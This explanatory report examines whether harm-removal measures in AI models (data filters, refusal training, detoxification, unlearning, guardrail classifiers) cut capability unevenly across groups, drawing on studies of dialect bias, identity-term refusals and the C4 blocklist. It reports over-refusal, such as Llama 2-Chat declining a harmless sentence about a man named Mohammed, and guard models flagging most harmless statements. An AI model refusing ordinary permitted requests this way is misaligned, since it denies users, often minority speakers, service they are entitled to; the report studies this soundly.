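# Whether removing harmful content from AI models degrades their capability unevenly across demographic groups

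## What does it mean for harm removal to cost some groups more?

*From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2-Chat, a chat model from Meta, completed "John got into the plane to" with John flying to Hawaii, but refused when the name was Mohammed, on the ground that references to harmful or violent acts are not appropriate.

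Companies that build language models and image generators try to keep them from producing hate speech, sexual images, weapon instructions and other harmful material. Each step they take to do this is a harm-removal intervention, and many of these steps also make the model somewhat worse at harmless work. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning ask whether that loss falls more heavily on text, requests and images tied to certain identities, dialects or bodies. They cannot tell from one refused request about someone named Mohammed whether the model lost an ability or only withheld it, whether the person typing was Muslim, or whether the model treated that name and others alike before its safety training.

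### What developers change

Data filtering removes harmful content before training begins. A developer runs classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) over the training data and deletes what they flag. OpenAI did this with violent and sexual images for its 2022 image generator, DALL·E 2. It set the classifiers to catch nearly all such images, even though they would also flag many acceptable ones. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that a model can learn missing material later, but making it forget something is difficult. The filters removed roughly 5 percent of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

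*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, cites emerging evidence that filtering prevents complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, better than simple ones, such as writing offensive text. A developer who filters out offensive text may therefore lose material about a group and still have a model that can insult that group.

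Refusal training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give answers like those they rated highly. Developers also write attacks on their own model and train it to refuse them. The dangerous knowledge can stay in the weights throughout. If the model starts refusing harmless requests too, this is called over-refusal.

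Detoxification targets toxic language specifically, and it can change a model's weights or its decoding, the process by which the model picks its next word. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried four techniques on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One continued training the model on nontoxic text, which changes its weights. The other three left the weights unchanged. PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state while it writes, GeDi mixes in word probabilities from a second, smaller model, and output filtering draws ten continuations and returns the least toxic. In *Position*, a paper on terminology, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) list constraints on decoding among the current ways to control a system without changing its parameters.

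Unlearning changes a model after training so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word for a strict case, in which a developer names a forget set, the training examples to remove, and the finished model should be nearly indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without them. The developer also needs a retain set, data on which performance must not drop. Much work under the same label has a looser aim, such as making certain answers unlikely, scrambling the model's internal representation of a topic, or training it to reply "I don't know". Concept erasure applies unlearning to image generators, with the aim of stopping them from depicting a chosen concept such as nudity.

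The last type of harm removal is the guardrail, a separate component that screens or alters prompts or outputs. It changes what users can access without changing the model itself. In Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, when a classifier flags a biology request, the system sends it to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that a classifier flags as harmful, would be high. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules for the classifier and retrained it, which cut these diversions by about 85 percent in its tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The later Fable 5.2 also runs classifiers on every request, and it blocks some requests without giving a substitute answer, according to Anthropic's support pages.

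Most products stack several of these layers. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes an image service in which the chat model could decline to write the prompt, so the request never reached the image generator. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of openly downloadable language models, found that data filtering resisted some attacks better when combined with circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful content. But stacking also means that a tester who sees only the finished product can find that one group gets worse service and still not know which layer to fix.

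### Lost, withheld, blocked or shifted

People often speak of "degraded capability" when they mean any of four quite different results.

The model may have lost an ability outright. This is the hardest result to establish, because a model's outputs are only loosely connected to its training data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and still get a model that draws something very like him, since models generalise from the rest. It is also easy to mistake suppressed information for deleted information. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers by steering the models' internal features to try to restore the supposedly deleted information. Most methods had only suppressed it. For language models, Yoon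 and colleagues collect cases in which a paraphrase, a question in another language or a little extra training brought "forgotten" material back. These studies concern knowledge that developers meant to remove, but the same caution applies to knowledge they meant to keep, so a model that stops producing good text about a group may still be able to produce it.

Alternatively, the model may be able to do the task but refuse. That is probably what happened in the aeroplane case, since a model that can finish the sentence for John can presumably finish it for Mohammed too.

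In other cases, a filter blocks the request before it reaches the model. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) compared image prompts written in Standard American English with the same prompts in five other varieties of English. One text filter flagged harmless prompts more often in some of these dialects, while dialect had little effect on the image generator behind it.

The fourth result involves no failure at all in the ordinary sense. The model's default output shifts. When OpenAI trained one image model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, both drew mostly men for the prompt "a ceo", and the filtered one drew men almost exclusively. Nobody had asked for a woman, so the model refused nothing, and it might have drawn a female executive perfectly well on request. (OpenAI then gave extra weight to the kinds of images the filter had thinned out, and the behaviour moved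 much closer to that of the unfiltered model.)

The difference matters most because each problem needs a different remedy. A company can retrain a faulty guardrail in weeks, as Anthropic did, and the model behind it is as capable as before. Fixing over-refusal requires new safety training. If the model has lost the ability, someone has to find the missing data and train the model again, and that data may be scarce for a dialect with little written text. To correct a shifted default, someone has to decide what mix of people the prompt "a ceo" should produce.

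### Speaker, subject and person depicted

Members of a group can also have different roles in an exchange. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) separates bias in text by the gender of the person speaking, the person spoken to and the person spoken about. With a chatbot, the first two are usually the same person, because whoever types the prompt also receives the reply. Image generators add another role, the person in the picture.

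Dialect is the clearest case of harm removal affecting a group's members as speakers. African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, and a request written in it can be about anything, such as a photograph of an unmade bed. If a filter blocks that request, the person who wrote it bears the loss.

Mohammed, by contrast, is the person being written about. The writer may be his colleague, his teacher or a novelist with no tie to any Muslim community. Explicit identity words can have the same effect as names. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of refusals across language models, found that such words alone could trigger refusal of a harmless prompt, which restricts legitimate discussion of the communities they name. In the "a ceo" example, the prompt mentions no group, and women are affected because they are missing from the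 images.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, makes a related distinction between fairness to the user and fairness to people whom a system ranks or judges. In its example, Lakisha uses a chatbot to write a reference letter for Emily. Lakisha may get better or worse help because of her own name, and Emily has a stake in the letter even though she never uses the chatbot.

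Experiments have to test the treatment of the people a text is about separately from the treatment of speakers. To test the first, a researcher changes only the name in the text. Testing the second means rewriting the text in a dialect while keeping its content the same. Xu and colleagues ran separate tests on tweets in African American English and on tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". A single score for "bias against minorities" would have combined two problems that may have different causes.

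### Two kinds of harm

Most of this research takes its vocabulary of harm from surveys such as Shelby, Rismani and colleagues' *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022). A representational harm occurs when a system's output demeans, stereotypes or erases a group. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. The survey's example is speech recognition, where one study found word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Part of the harm is the extra work people do when they change how they talk so that the system can recognize their speech.

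*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) adds that a quality-of-service harm often results immediately from an output, while an entrenched stereotype can take longer to cause harm.

Developers detoxify a model or train it to refuse largely to prevent representational harm. If the model then serves some people worse, they have replaced one kind of harm with another. Sometimes a single reply does both kinds of harm, as when the refusal about Mohammed withheld a trivial service and brought up violence that nobody had mentioned.

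### The induced gap

Unequal performance after an intervention does not show that the intervention caused it. GPT-2 was already about three times worse on AAE than on white-aligned English, measured by perplexity (roughly, how unexpected a model finds a text), before Xu and colleagues detoxified it. The inequality that harm removal adds is the induced gap, which is the difference between the capability losses it causes for two groups.

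Suppose a model succeeds on 90 percent of harmless requests connected with group A and 80 percent of those connected with group B. After safety training, the rates fall to 85 and 60 percent.

| | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Group B | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Gap between A and B | 10 points | 25 points | |

The gap has grown from 10 points to 25, so the induced gap is 15 points, which is also the difference between the two groups' losses (20 − 5). The original 10-point gap is a real problem, but safety training did not create it and undoing that training would not remove it. An induced gap is negative when an intervention narrows an existing gap.

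The closest precedent comes from model compression. Pruning deletes many of a network's weights so that the network can run on smaller devices, and *Balancing Act* (Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues, 2023) measures how unequally this affects different groups. It calculates how much accuracy each group loses and defines the disparity as the largest loss minus the smallest. *Balancing Act* argues that pruning should change each group's accuracy by roughly the same amount, rather than make the groups equally accurate, since the full model may already have been unequal. In one of its experiments with face images, pruning removed 90 percent of the weights. After ordinary retraining, the group labelled "Others" had lost about 10 percentage points more accuracy on the training images than the dataset as a whole.

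Measuring these effects requires a version of the model from before harm removal, which outsiders seldom have for commercial models. Chehbouni and colleagues used the older Llama 1 as a baseline. It had gone through less safety work and refused none of their prompts, but its safeguards are not the only difference between it and the newer model. A better design compares two versions of the same model. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) did this for hiring decisions, comparing ten base models with their instruction-tuned counterparts. Tuning increased the advantage the models gave to female and Black candidates and the penalty they gave to disabled candidates. This is good evidence that later training can make a model favour some groups more and others less. However, the study does not measure the induced gap, because it tests judgements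 about candidates rather than capability, and instruction tuning covers much more than harm removal.

Such training can also reduce bias. Eloundou and colleagues compared OpenAI models before and after reinforcement learning and found that harmful stereotyping based on the user's name was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards.

The measure of success also has to suit the outcome. A count of useful answers to harmless requests falls with lost abilities, refusals and blocked prompts, but doesn't distinguish between them. It can also miss a change in who appears in the output by default, which has to be measured by comparing outputs before and after removal. Which group lost more can depend on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of the starting rate. If group A's success rate fell from 90 to 80 percent and group B's from 50 to 42 percent, A would have lost more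 points, but B would have lost a larger share (16 percent against 11). Sampling error and poorly matched prompts can distort any of these figures.

People most often overlook an induced gap by looking only at averages. If group B makes up 5 percent of the test in the first example, the overall success rate falls from 89.5 to 83.75 percent, a drop of 5.75 points. If B had lost only 5 points, like A, the drop would have been 5 points. B's extra loss of 15 points therefore adds only 0.75 points to the overall drop, and a developer who looks only at the overall rate would probably attribute the drop to the usual effect of safety training.

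## Why would a safety classifier mistake a group for a harm?

When removing harmful content creates a capability gap between groups, the gap often begins in a classifier. Data filters, detoxification and guardrails usually depend on a classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise harm. If it treats a word for a group, or the grammar of a dialect, as a sign of harm, the error spreads to whatever developers build on it. Xu and colleagues blamed the damage done by their four detoxification techniques on the labelled comments that all four relied on.

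Labelled examples can mislead a classifier in two ways. The examples may include too much abuse that mentions a group and too little ordinary talk about it, which is sampling bias. The people who label them may also mark harmless examples as harmful, which is annotation bias.

### Sampling bias

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues built a classifier from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave the discussion. The classifier gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments.

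Bayes' rule converts these frequencies into the probability that a comment containing "gay" is toxic. The calculation also needs a base rate, the share of all comments that are toxic. Raters had marked 9.6 percent of the study's test comments as toxic, and if the same rate holds for the rest of the data, then:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

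In other words, 100,000 comments would include 500 with the word "gay", and 288 of those would be toxic. The same calculation gives very different results for other words. (The published frequencies are rounded, so the last column is approximate.)

| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Chance that a comment with the word is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
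| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |

A classifier given only the word "gay" would therefore make fewer mistakes by labeling the comment toxic. But it is given the whole comment, so it should learn to discount the word when the rest is harmless. Dixon and colleagues used a neural network that could do this in principle, but they concluded that it had too few examples to learn from. By the arithmetic above, the training data held only about 270 harmless comments containing "gay".

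They then tested this explanation by retraining the classifier with 4,620 added passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen so that the over-represented words also appeared in plenty of harmless text. The differences in false positive rate between identity words shrank by 29 percent. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages did not help. The imbalance was therefore a cause of the bias, though probably not the only one, since sizeable differences remained.

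Sampling bias can affect dialects too. Abuse is rare in a random sample of tweets, so researchers often search for tweets containing suspicious words, and some of those words are everyday vocabulary in African American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets. They then ran the classifiers on other tweets from users whose language a statistical model had associated with Black or white Americans. The classifier trained on one keyword-based collection classified 17.3 percent of the Black-aligned tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5 percent of the white-aligned tweets.

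Much of this gap may come from a few words. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same keyword, most disparities shrank and some reversed. Among tweets containing a reclaimed form of a racial slur, the same classifier labelled 58 percent of the black-aligned tweets and 65 percent of the white-aligned ones as hate speech. Other gaps persisted. Two of the classifiers still labelled black-aligned tweets with that word as sexist about one and a half times as often as white-aligned ones. These figures are not error rates, because nobody had checked which tweets were abusive.

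### Annotation bias

In 2019 Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95 percent. Speakers of African American English understand both sentences as harmless. Sap, Card and colleagues, who give this example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), suspected that the people labelling the training data had misread the dialect.

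Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets labelled by paid online workers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. Tweets that were probably in African American English (AAE) were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the first (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the second (0.35). Among tweets the workers had labelled inoffensive, a classifier trained on the first collection called 46 percent of those in AAE offensive, compared with 9 percent of the white-aligned ones. These errors came on top of any bias in the labels themselves. On a separate set of 56 million tweets, classifiers trained on each collection were more than twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive or abusive as they were white-aligned tweets. The disparity was smaller, about 1.5 times, when the researchers grouped tweets by the race that users had reported in a survey.

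Correlations like these could also arise if the AAE tweets really were more offensive. The researchers ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets to find out how much the ratings depended on the annotators. Workers who saw only the text said an AAE tweet could be offensive to someone 42.5 percent of the time. The figure was 33.1 percent for a second group, who were told the tweet's likely dialect, and 30.1 percent for a third, who were encouraged to think about the author's likely race.

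The tweets were the same in each case, so the labels depended partly on what the workers knew about the speaker. But the lower figures may not be the correct ones. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that workers who have just read a reminder about race may hold back from calling a tweet offensive to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Annotators' own beliefs also affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people rate 15 posts and another 173 people rate 571 posts. In the first group, those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as much less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and were slightly more inclined to call posts in African American English (AAE) racist (a correlation of 0.09). In the second group, conservative annotators found AAE posts more offensive than liberal ones did.

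In these studies, annotators' race made no significant difference to how offensive they found AAE posts, so hiring more Black annotators may not be enough to correct the labels. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled one of the five collections that Davidson and colleagues tested, and the classifier trained on it still marked black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

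### Thresholds set to catch everything

Most classifiers produce a score, and developers choose the threshold above which the system acts. Developers who worry more about missing harm than about losing harmless material set it low, as OpenAI did for its image filter. A low threshold causes some loss of harmless material for every group, but the loss is greater for groups where biased training has already raised the scores of harmless text.

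Suppose harmless text connected with group A scores 0 on average, harmless text connected with group B scores 1, and harmful text scores 3. Each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Harmful text missed | Harmless A text flagged | Harmless B text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 2% | 16% |
| 1 | 2% | 16% | 50% |

Lowering the threshold catches nearly all the harm, but it also flags another 14 percent of A's harmless text and another 34 percent of B's. B's rate falls from seven times A's to about three times, so a developer who looked only at the ratio would think the lower threshold was fairer. If the threshold goes low enough, the system flags nearly everything and the gap between the groups closes again.

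In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open toxicity model, on 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the others. The model flagged more of the AAE tweets at every threshold except the extremes, so no usable threshold would have made the two rates equal. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless, but some of the gap may reflect tweets that were not.

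A newer system flagged far more harmless text under a strict setting. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested a small version of Qwen3Guard, a language model trained to act as a guardrail, on harmless statements that resemble hate speech. Many of them mention minority groups or quote an insult in order to condemn it. The model can label a text "unsafe" or merely "controversial". It called 41 percent of the English statements unsafe. Under the strict setting, which also flags "controversial" text, it flagged between 78 and 85 percent of the statements in ten of the eleven languages tested, including English.

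### Why training does not correct the error

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average loss (a measure of error) over all the examples. For two groups, that average is:

average loss = (A's share of the data × loss on A) + (B's share of the data × loss on B)

Comments containing "gay" made up 0.5 percent of the Wikipedia data. If the loss on these comments starts out the same as on the rest, halving it lowers the average loss by only 0.25 percent. Reducing the loss on all the other comments by about 0.25 percent would have the same effect. A model's average loss can therefore keep falling while its errors about a small group remain or even grow. The same can happen when developers detoxify a language model or retrain it on filtered text, because its performance on a rare dialect also has little effect on the average.

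Standard tests average in the same way. Dixon and colleagues measured overall quality by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. On ordinary comments, the original classifier had an AUC of 0.960 and the repaired one 0.959, so choosing by AUC alone would have favored the original, even though it was more biased.

### Wording and behaviour

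Sabadin and colleagues, in a paper that mainly reviews earlier research, argue that all these errors occur because moderation systems respond to how a message is worded, while the harm lies in what the message does. In their example, an unknown adult writes "don't tell your mum about our chats" to a 13-year-old, and the child's older sibling sends the same words about a surprise present. A system that judges only wording has to treat the two messages alike. It will also flag harmless speech that looks like abuse and miss abuse that contains no suspicious words.

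Commercial moderation services have flagged harmless text and missed hateful text. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five services, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many replies to hate speech and too many reclaimed slurs, and missed hatred expressed in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did somewhat better than the rest.

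Large language models read whole passages, so they might be expected to avoid such mistakes. Sabadin and colleagues tested this by comparing a list of offensive words, a conventional toxicity classifier and three language models trained as guards. Each system had to tell harmless statements that resemble hate speech from hateful statements that contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. These are the English results:

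| System | Harmless statements flagged | Hateful statements missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% | 61% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% | 9% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 61% | 1% | 0.87 |

(The word list gives no scores, so its last figure is its average accuracy on the two kinds of statement. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.)

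The language models clearly do better, and the larger ones do best. Individual human annotators reached 0.99 on the same measure of accuracy, though the English test included only statements on which most annotators agreed. PolyGuard was best at ranking hateful statements above harmless ones, but its strict threshold made it flag more harmless statements than the word list did. Greater size did not help in Arabic or in Hindi written in Latin letters, where both larger models stayed close to chance.

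These results support the reply to the review more than its authors acknowledge. They treat any shortfall relative to native speakers as evidence that a system decides largely on wording, but a guard may also fall short because it follows a different policy, and all three guards were built for a different task, judging requests to a chatbot. The other half of the argument, that systems designed to recognise behaviour would treat communities more equally, remains untested. All three authors have ties to a company that develops such systems.

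Language models can also misjudge harmless text. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave several models about 1,400 items from seven safety tests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of the harmless items, including a sentence about how hard and how freeing it had been to come out to one's parents. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model of similar size, did not flag that sentence. OpenAI's newer gpt-5.4-mini flagged about 10 percent of the harmless items but missed 19 percent of the harmful ones. Hu did not break the results down by group or dialect, and neither Hu nor Sabadin and colleagues tested the strongest current models.

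Purpose-built guards can also wrongly flag a prompt because of a single word or phrase. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces one such guard, reports false alarms on harmless prompts that used "punish" or "burn it down" figuratively. It also reports that a notable portion of the apparent false alarms were arguably correct, because the test's labels were doubtful.

Dialect may be harder for these models than figurative speech. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Even after a passage in AAE, the models favored continuations in standard American English, most strongly after constructions such as "ain't nobody". The study measured text continuation rather than moderation, but it shows that a model can have the full context and still treat the dialect as something to correct.

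## Whose text do training-data filters remove?

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers throw most of it away. Google built C4, a widely used training corpus, by filtering about 1.1 billion English pages down to 365 million. A list of banned words removed only about 30 million of the discarded pages. The rest failed tests of format, length, repetition or language, which are unrelated to harm. So if a group's text is missing from a corpus, an auditor has to work out which filter removed it.

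### Filters for harm and filters for quality

Developers mainly use two kinds of filter to remove harmful text. A word blocklist removes every page that contains a listed word, whatever the context. C4 uses a list that was first written to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. A toxicity classifier scores each page or sentence, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold.

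Other filters aim to keep only readable text in the right language. Language identification programs estimate the probability that a page is in English, and C4 kept only pages with a probability of at least 99 percent. Quality filters either apply simple rules about length and repetition or use a classifier trained to tell reference text, such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages.

Quality filters do little to remove harmful text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested a quality classifier modelled on pages that Reddit users recommended. The classifier discarded 45 percent of the sentences in their sample but kept 69 percent of those that harm filters flagged. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models on differently filtered text and found that quality filtering made them produce more toxic language.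 One reason may be that books score high on quality but also contain a lot of profanity and sexual content.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also read 55 technical reports on language models and found that the recent ones seldom describe their filters well enough for anyone to reproduce them. Auditors therefore mostly run published filters on public data, and outsiders do not know what the filters used for the leading commercial models remove.

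### The C4 blocklist

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without its blocklist and compared the two versions. The blocklist had removed about 8 percent of all pages. They used a statistical model of dialect, trained on 60 million tweets and US census data, to see whose pages these were.

| Most likely dialect of the page | Share removed by the blocklist |
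|---|---|
| African American English (AAE) | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

After filtering, AAE made up 0.07 percent of the corpus.

For words about identity, Dodge and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, a measure of association. For each term it amounts to:

log (removal rate for pages with the term / removal rate for all pages)

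Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest association with removal, ahead of terms for race and ethnicity. The audit reports these associations but not removal rates, so it does not show what share of pages mentioning "gay" the blocklist removed.

Many of the removed pages were harmless. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Some of these were about marriage or dating. They also sorted 100,000 removed pages on all subjects into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual, and others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Most of the "lesbian" and "gay" pages in the small sample really were sexual or offensive, then, and the blocklist may have made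 just as many mistakes on other subjects. (Sorting pages by vocabulary is too rough a method to settle this.)

### How much of it was African American English?

The dialect model was built for tweets and often misclassifies web pages. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente et al., 2025) applied it to 12 training corpora. The model labelled 447,032 pages of C4 as AAE without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a drop of 37 percent, close to the earlier figure. But when three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of these pages, they found features of AAE in only a minority.

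The model was least accurate on the pages it rated most likely to be AAE. The readers found AAE features in 45 percent of the pages it had given a probability of 50 to 60 percent, but in only 23 percent of those it had put above 90 percent. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The true removal rate for pages in AAE could therefore be well above or below 42 percent.

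Even the pages that did contain AAE features were often poor examples of the dialect. Among those that survived the blocklist, the readers thought 51 percent were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human, and others came from company accounts imitating the dialect in their marketing. At least 12 percent of the surviving pages that the model had labelled as AAE shared a run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with hip-hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to everyday speech. The readers also thought that about a quarter of the surviving pages they rated reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed on this no better than chance.

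A developer who dropped the blocklist would therefore get more AAE, but also more lyrics and, by the readers' ratings, more stereotypes. The blocklist also changed the grammar of the AAE that remained. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and much rarer afterwards.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality on pages from another corpus, RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of them gave lower average scores to pages labelled as AAE than to pages labelled as white-aligned, which makes those pages more likely to be discarded. How much a filter removes depends on the threshold the developer sets, so these averages are not removal rates. The test used only pages that the dialect model had rated at least 80 percent likely to be in their labelled dialect. In C4, the native speakers had found AAE features in fewer than a third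 of the pages rated that high for AAE, so some of the low scores may reflect junk text rather than dialect.

Most of the filters also scored transcripts of AAE conversation higher than AAE tweets or hip-hop lyrics. But few such transcripts are available online, so better filters would add little natural AAE to a corpus unless developers also looked for new sources.

### Women and transgender people

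Harm filters can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. Stranisci and Hardmeier took samples from Common Crawl, each containing about 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin they could look up. They counted how many mentions each filter removed. Their "post-colonial" category includes people from former colonies and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

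| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist, applied to sentences | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier based on Reddit links | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

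The blocklist removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men, but women's share of all mentions fell only from 21.5 percent to 21.2 percent. The quality classifier based on Reddit links raised their share to 24.7 percent because it removed many more mentions of men. In a corpus that had gone through both filters, the loss of text about women would be easy to miss.

Some of that loss was intended. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five in the unfiltered text. Few people would object to removing pornography, but a model trained without it could learn less about the women who appear in it, including anything on the same pages about their lives and work.

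*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to transgender people. Among sentences that at least one of the study's four filters had flagged, C4's blocklist flagged 77 percent of those that mentioned transgender people and 49 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. Because these figures exclude sentences that no filter flagged, they are weak evidence of how often the blocklist would remove an ordinary sentence about a transgender person.

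Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences for the same study and would have kept 88.5 percent of the text that the filters flagged. The researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the filters are probably not wrong that often in general.

### Gaps from quality and language filters

Filters can treat groups unequally even when they aren't meant to remove harmful content. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where the owners describe who they are and often where they live. They then ran another page from each site through six quality filters and four language identification programs.

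The filters removed pages from some occupations and places more often than others. Lucy and colleagues set the quality classifiers to discard roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, and one based on Wikipedia, books and pages recommended on Reddit removed 33 percent of the pages by home inspectors. Overall, the quality classifiers gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations. One of the language-identification programs was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but contained many foreign names, which led the program to misclassify them as non-English. Pages from Asia still got the lowest language scores when the researchers compared pages on the same topic.

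Lucy and colleagues did not study race or gender, because people seldom state either on such pages. The regional gaps they found would remain even if developers stopped filtering for toxicity, so harm removal does not cause them. In a finished model, though, these gaps could easily be mistaken for effects of harm removal.

### From missing text to lost ability

Dodge and colleagues wrote that models trained without this text will perform poorly on text from and about minorities. Their audit compared corpora rather than models, so it did not test this prediction, and a high removal rate may not cause a large loss of ability.

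Suppose a corpus has a million harmless documents, 5 percent of them from one group. A filter removes 2 percent of the other documents and 8 percent of that group's.

| | Before | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 950,000 | 19,000 | 931,000 |
| Group | 50,000 | 4,000 | 46,000 |
| Group's share | 5.0% | | 4.7% |

The filter is four times as likely to remove the group's documents, but the model still trains on 92 percent of them. The effect of losing 4,000 documents depends on what was in them. If they resembled the 46,000 that remain, the model might perform almost as well without them. If they included most of the corpus's plain-language advice on sexual health for gay men, the model might become much worse at that subject and no worse at anything else.

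Measuring how filtering affects ability requires training models on filtered and unfiltered text and testing them for each group. A DeepMind team did this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021). They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, and three more on versions of C4 without the documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity on Perspective. These thresholds left 85, 57 and 22 percent of the documents, respectively.

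The team measured each model's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, where a higher loss means worse predictions. They tested the models on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and about four American ethnic groups, and on tweets in AAE and white-aligned English. For each group, they calculated how much higher the filtered model's loss was than the unfiltered model's on the same text. They then compared these increases between groups to get the induced gap.

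Filtering raised loss for every group, but by different amounts. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well (losses of 3.412 and 3.414), but the filtered model did worse on text about the women than on text about the men. AAE tweets started with a higher loss than white-aligned tweets (5.53 against 4.77), and their loss also rose more. Among the ethnic groups, loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. An audit of the filtered model alone could have missed this damage.

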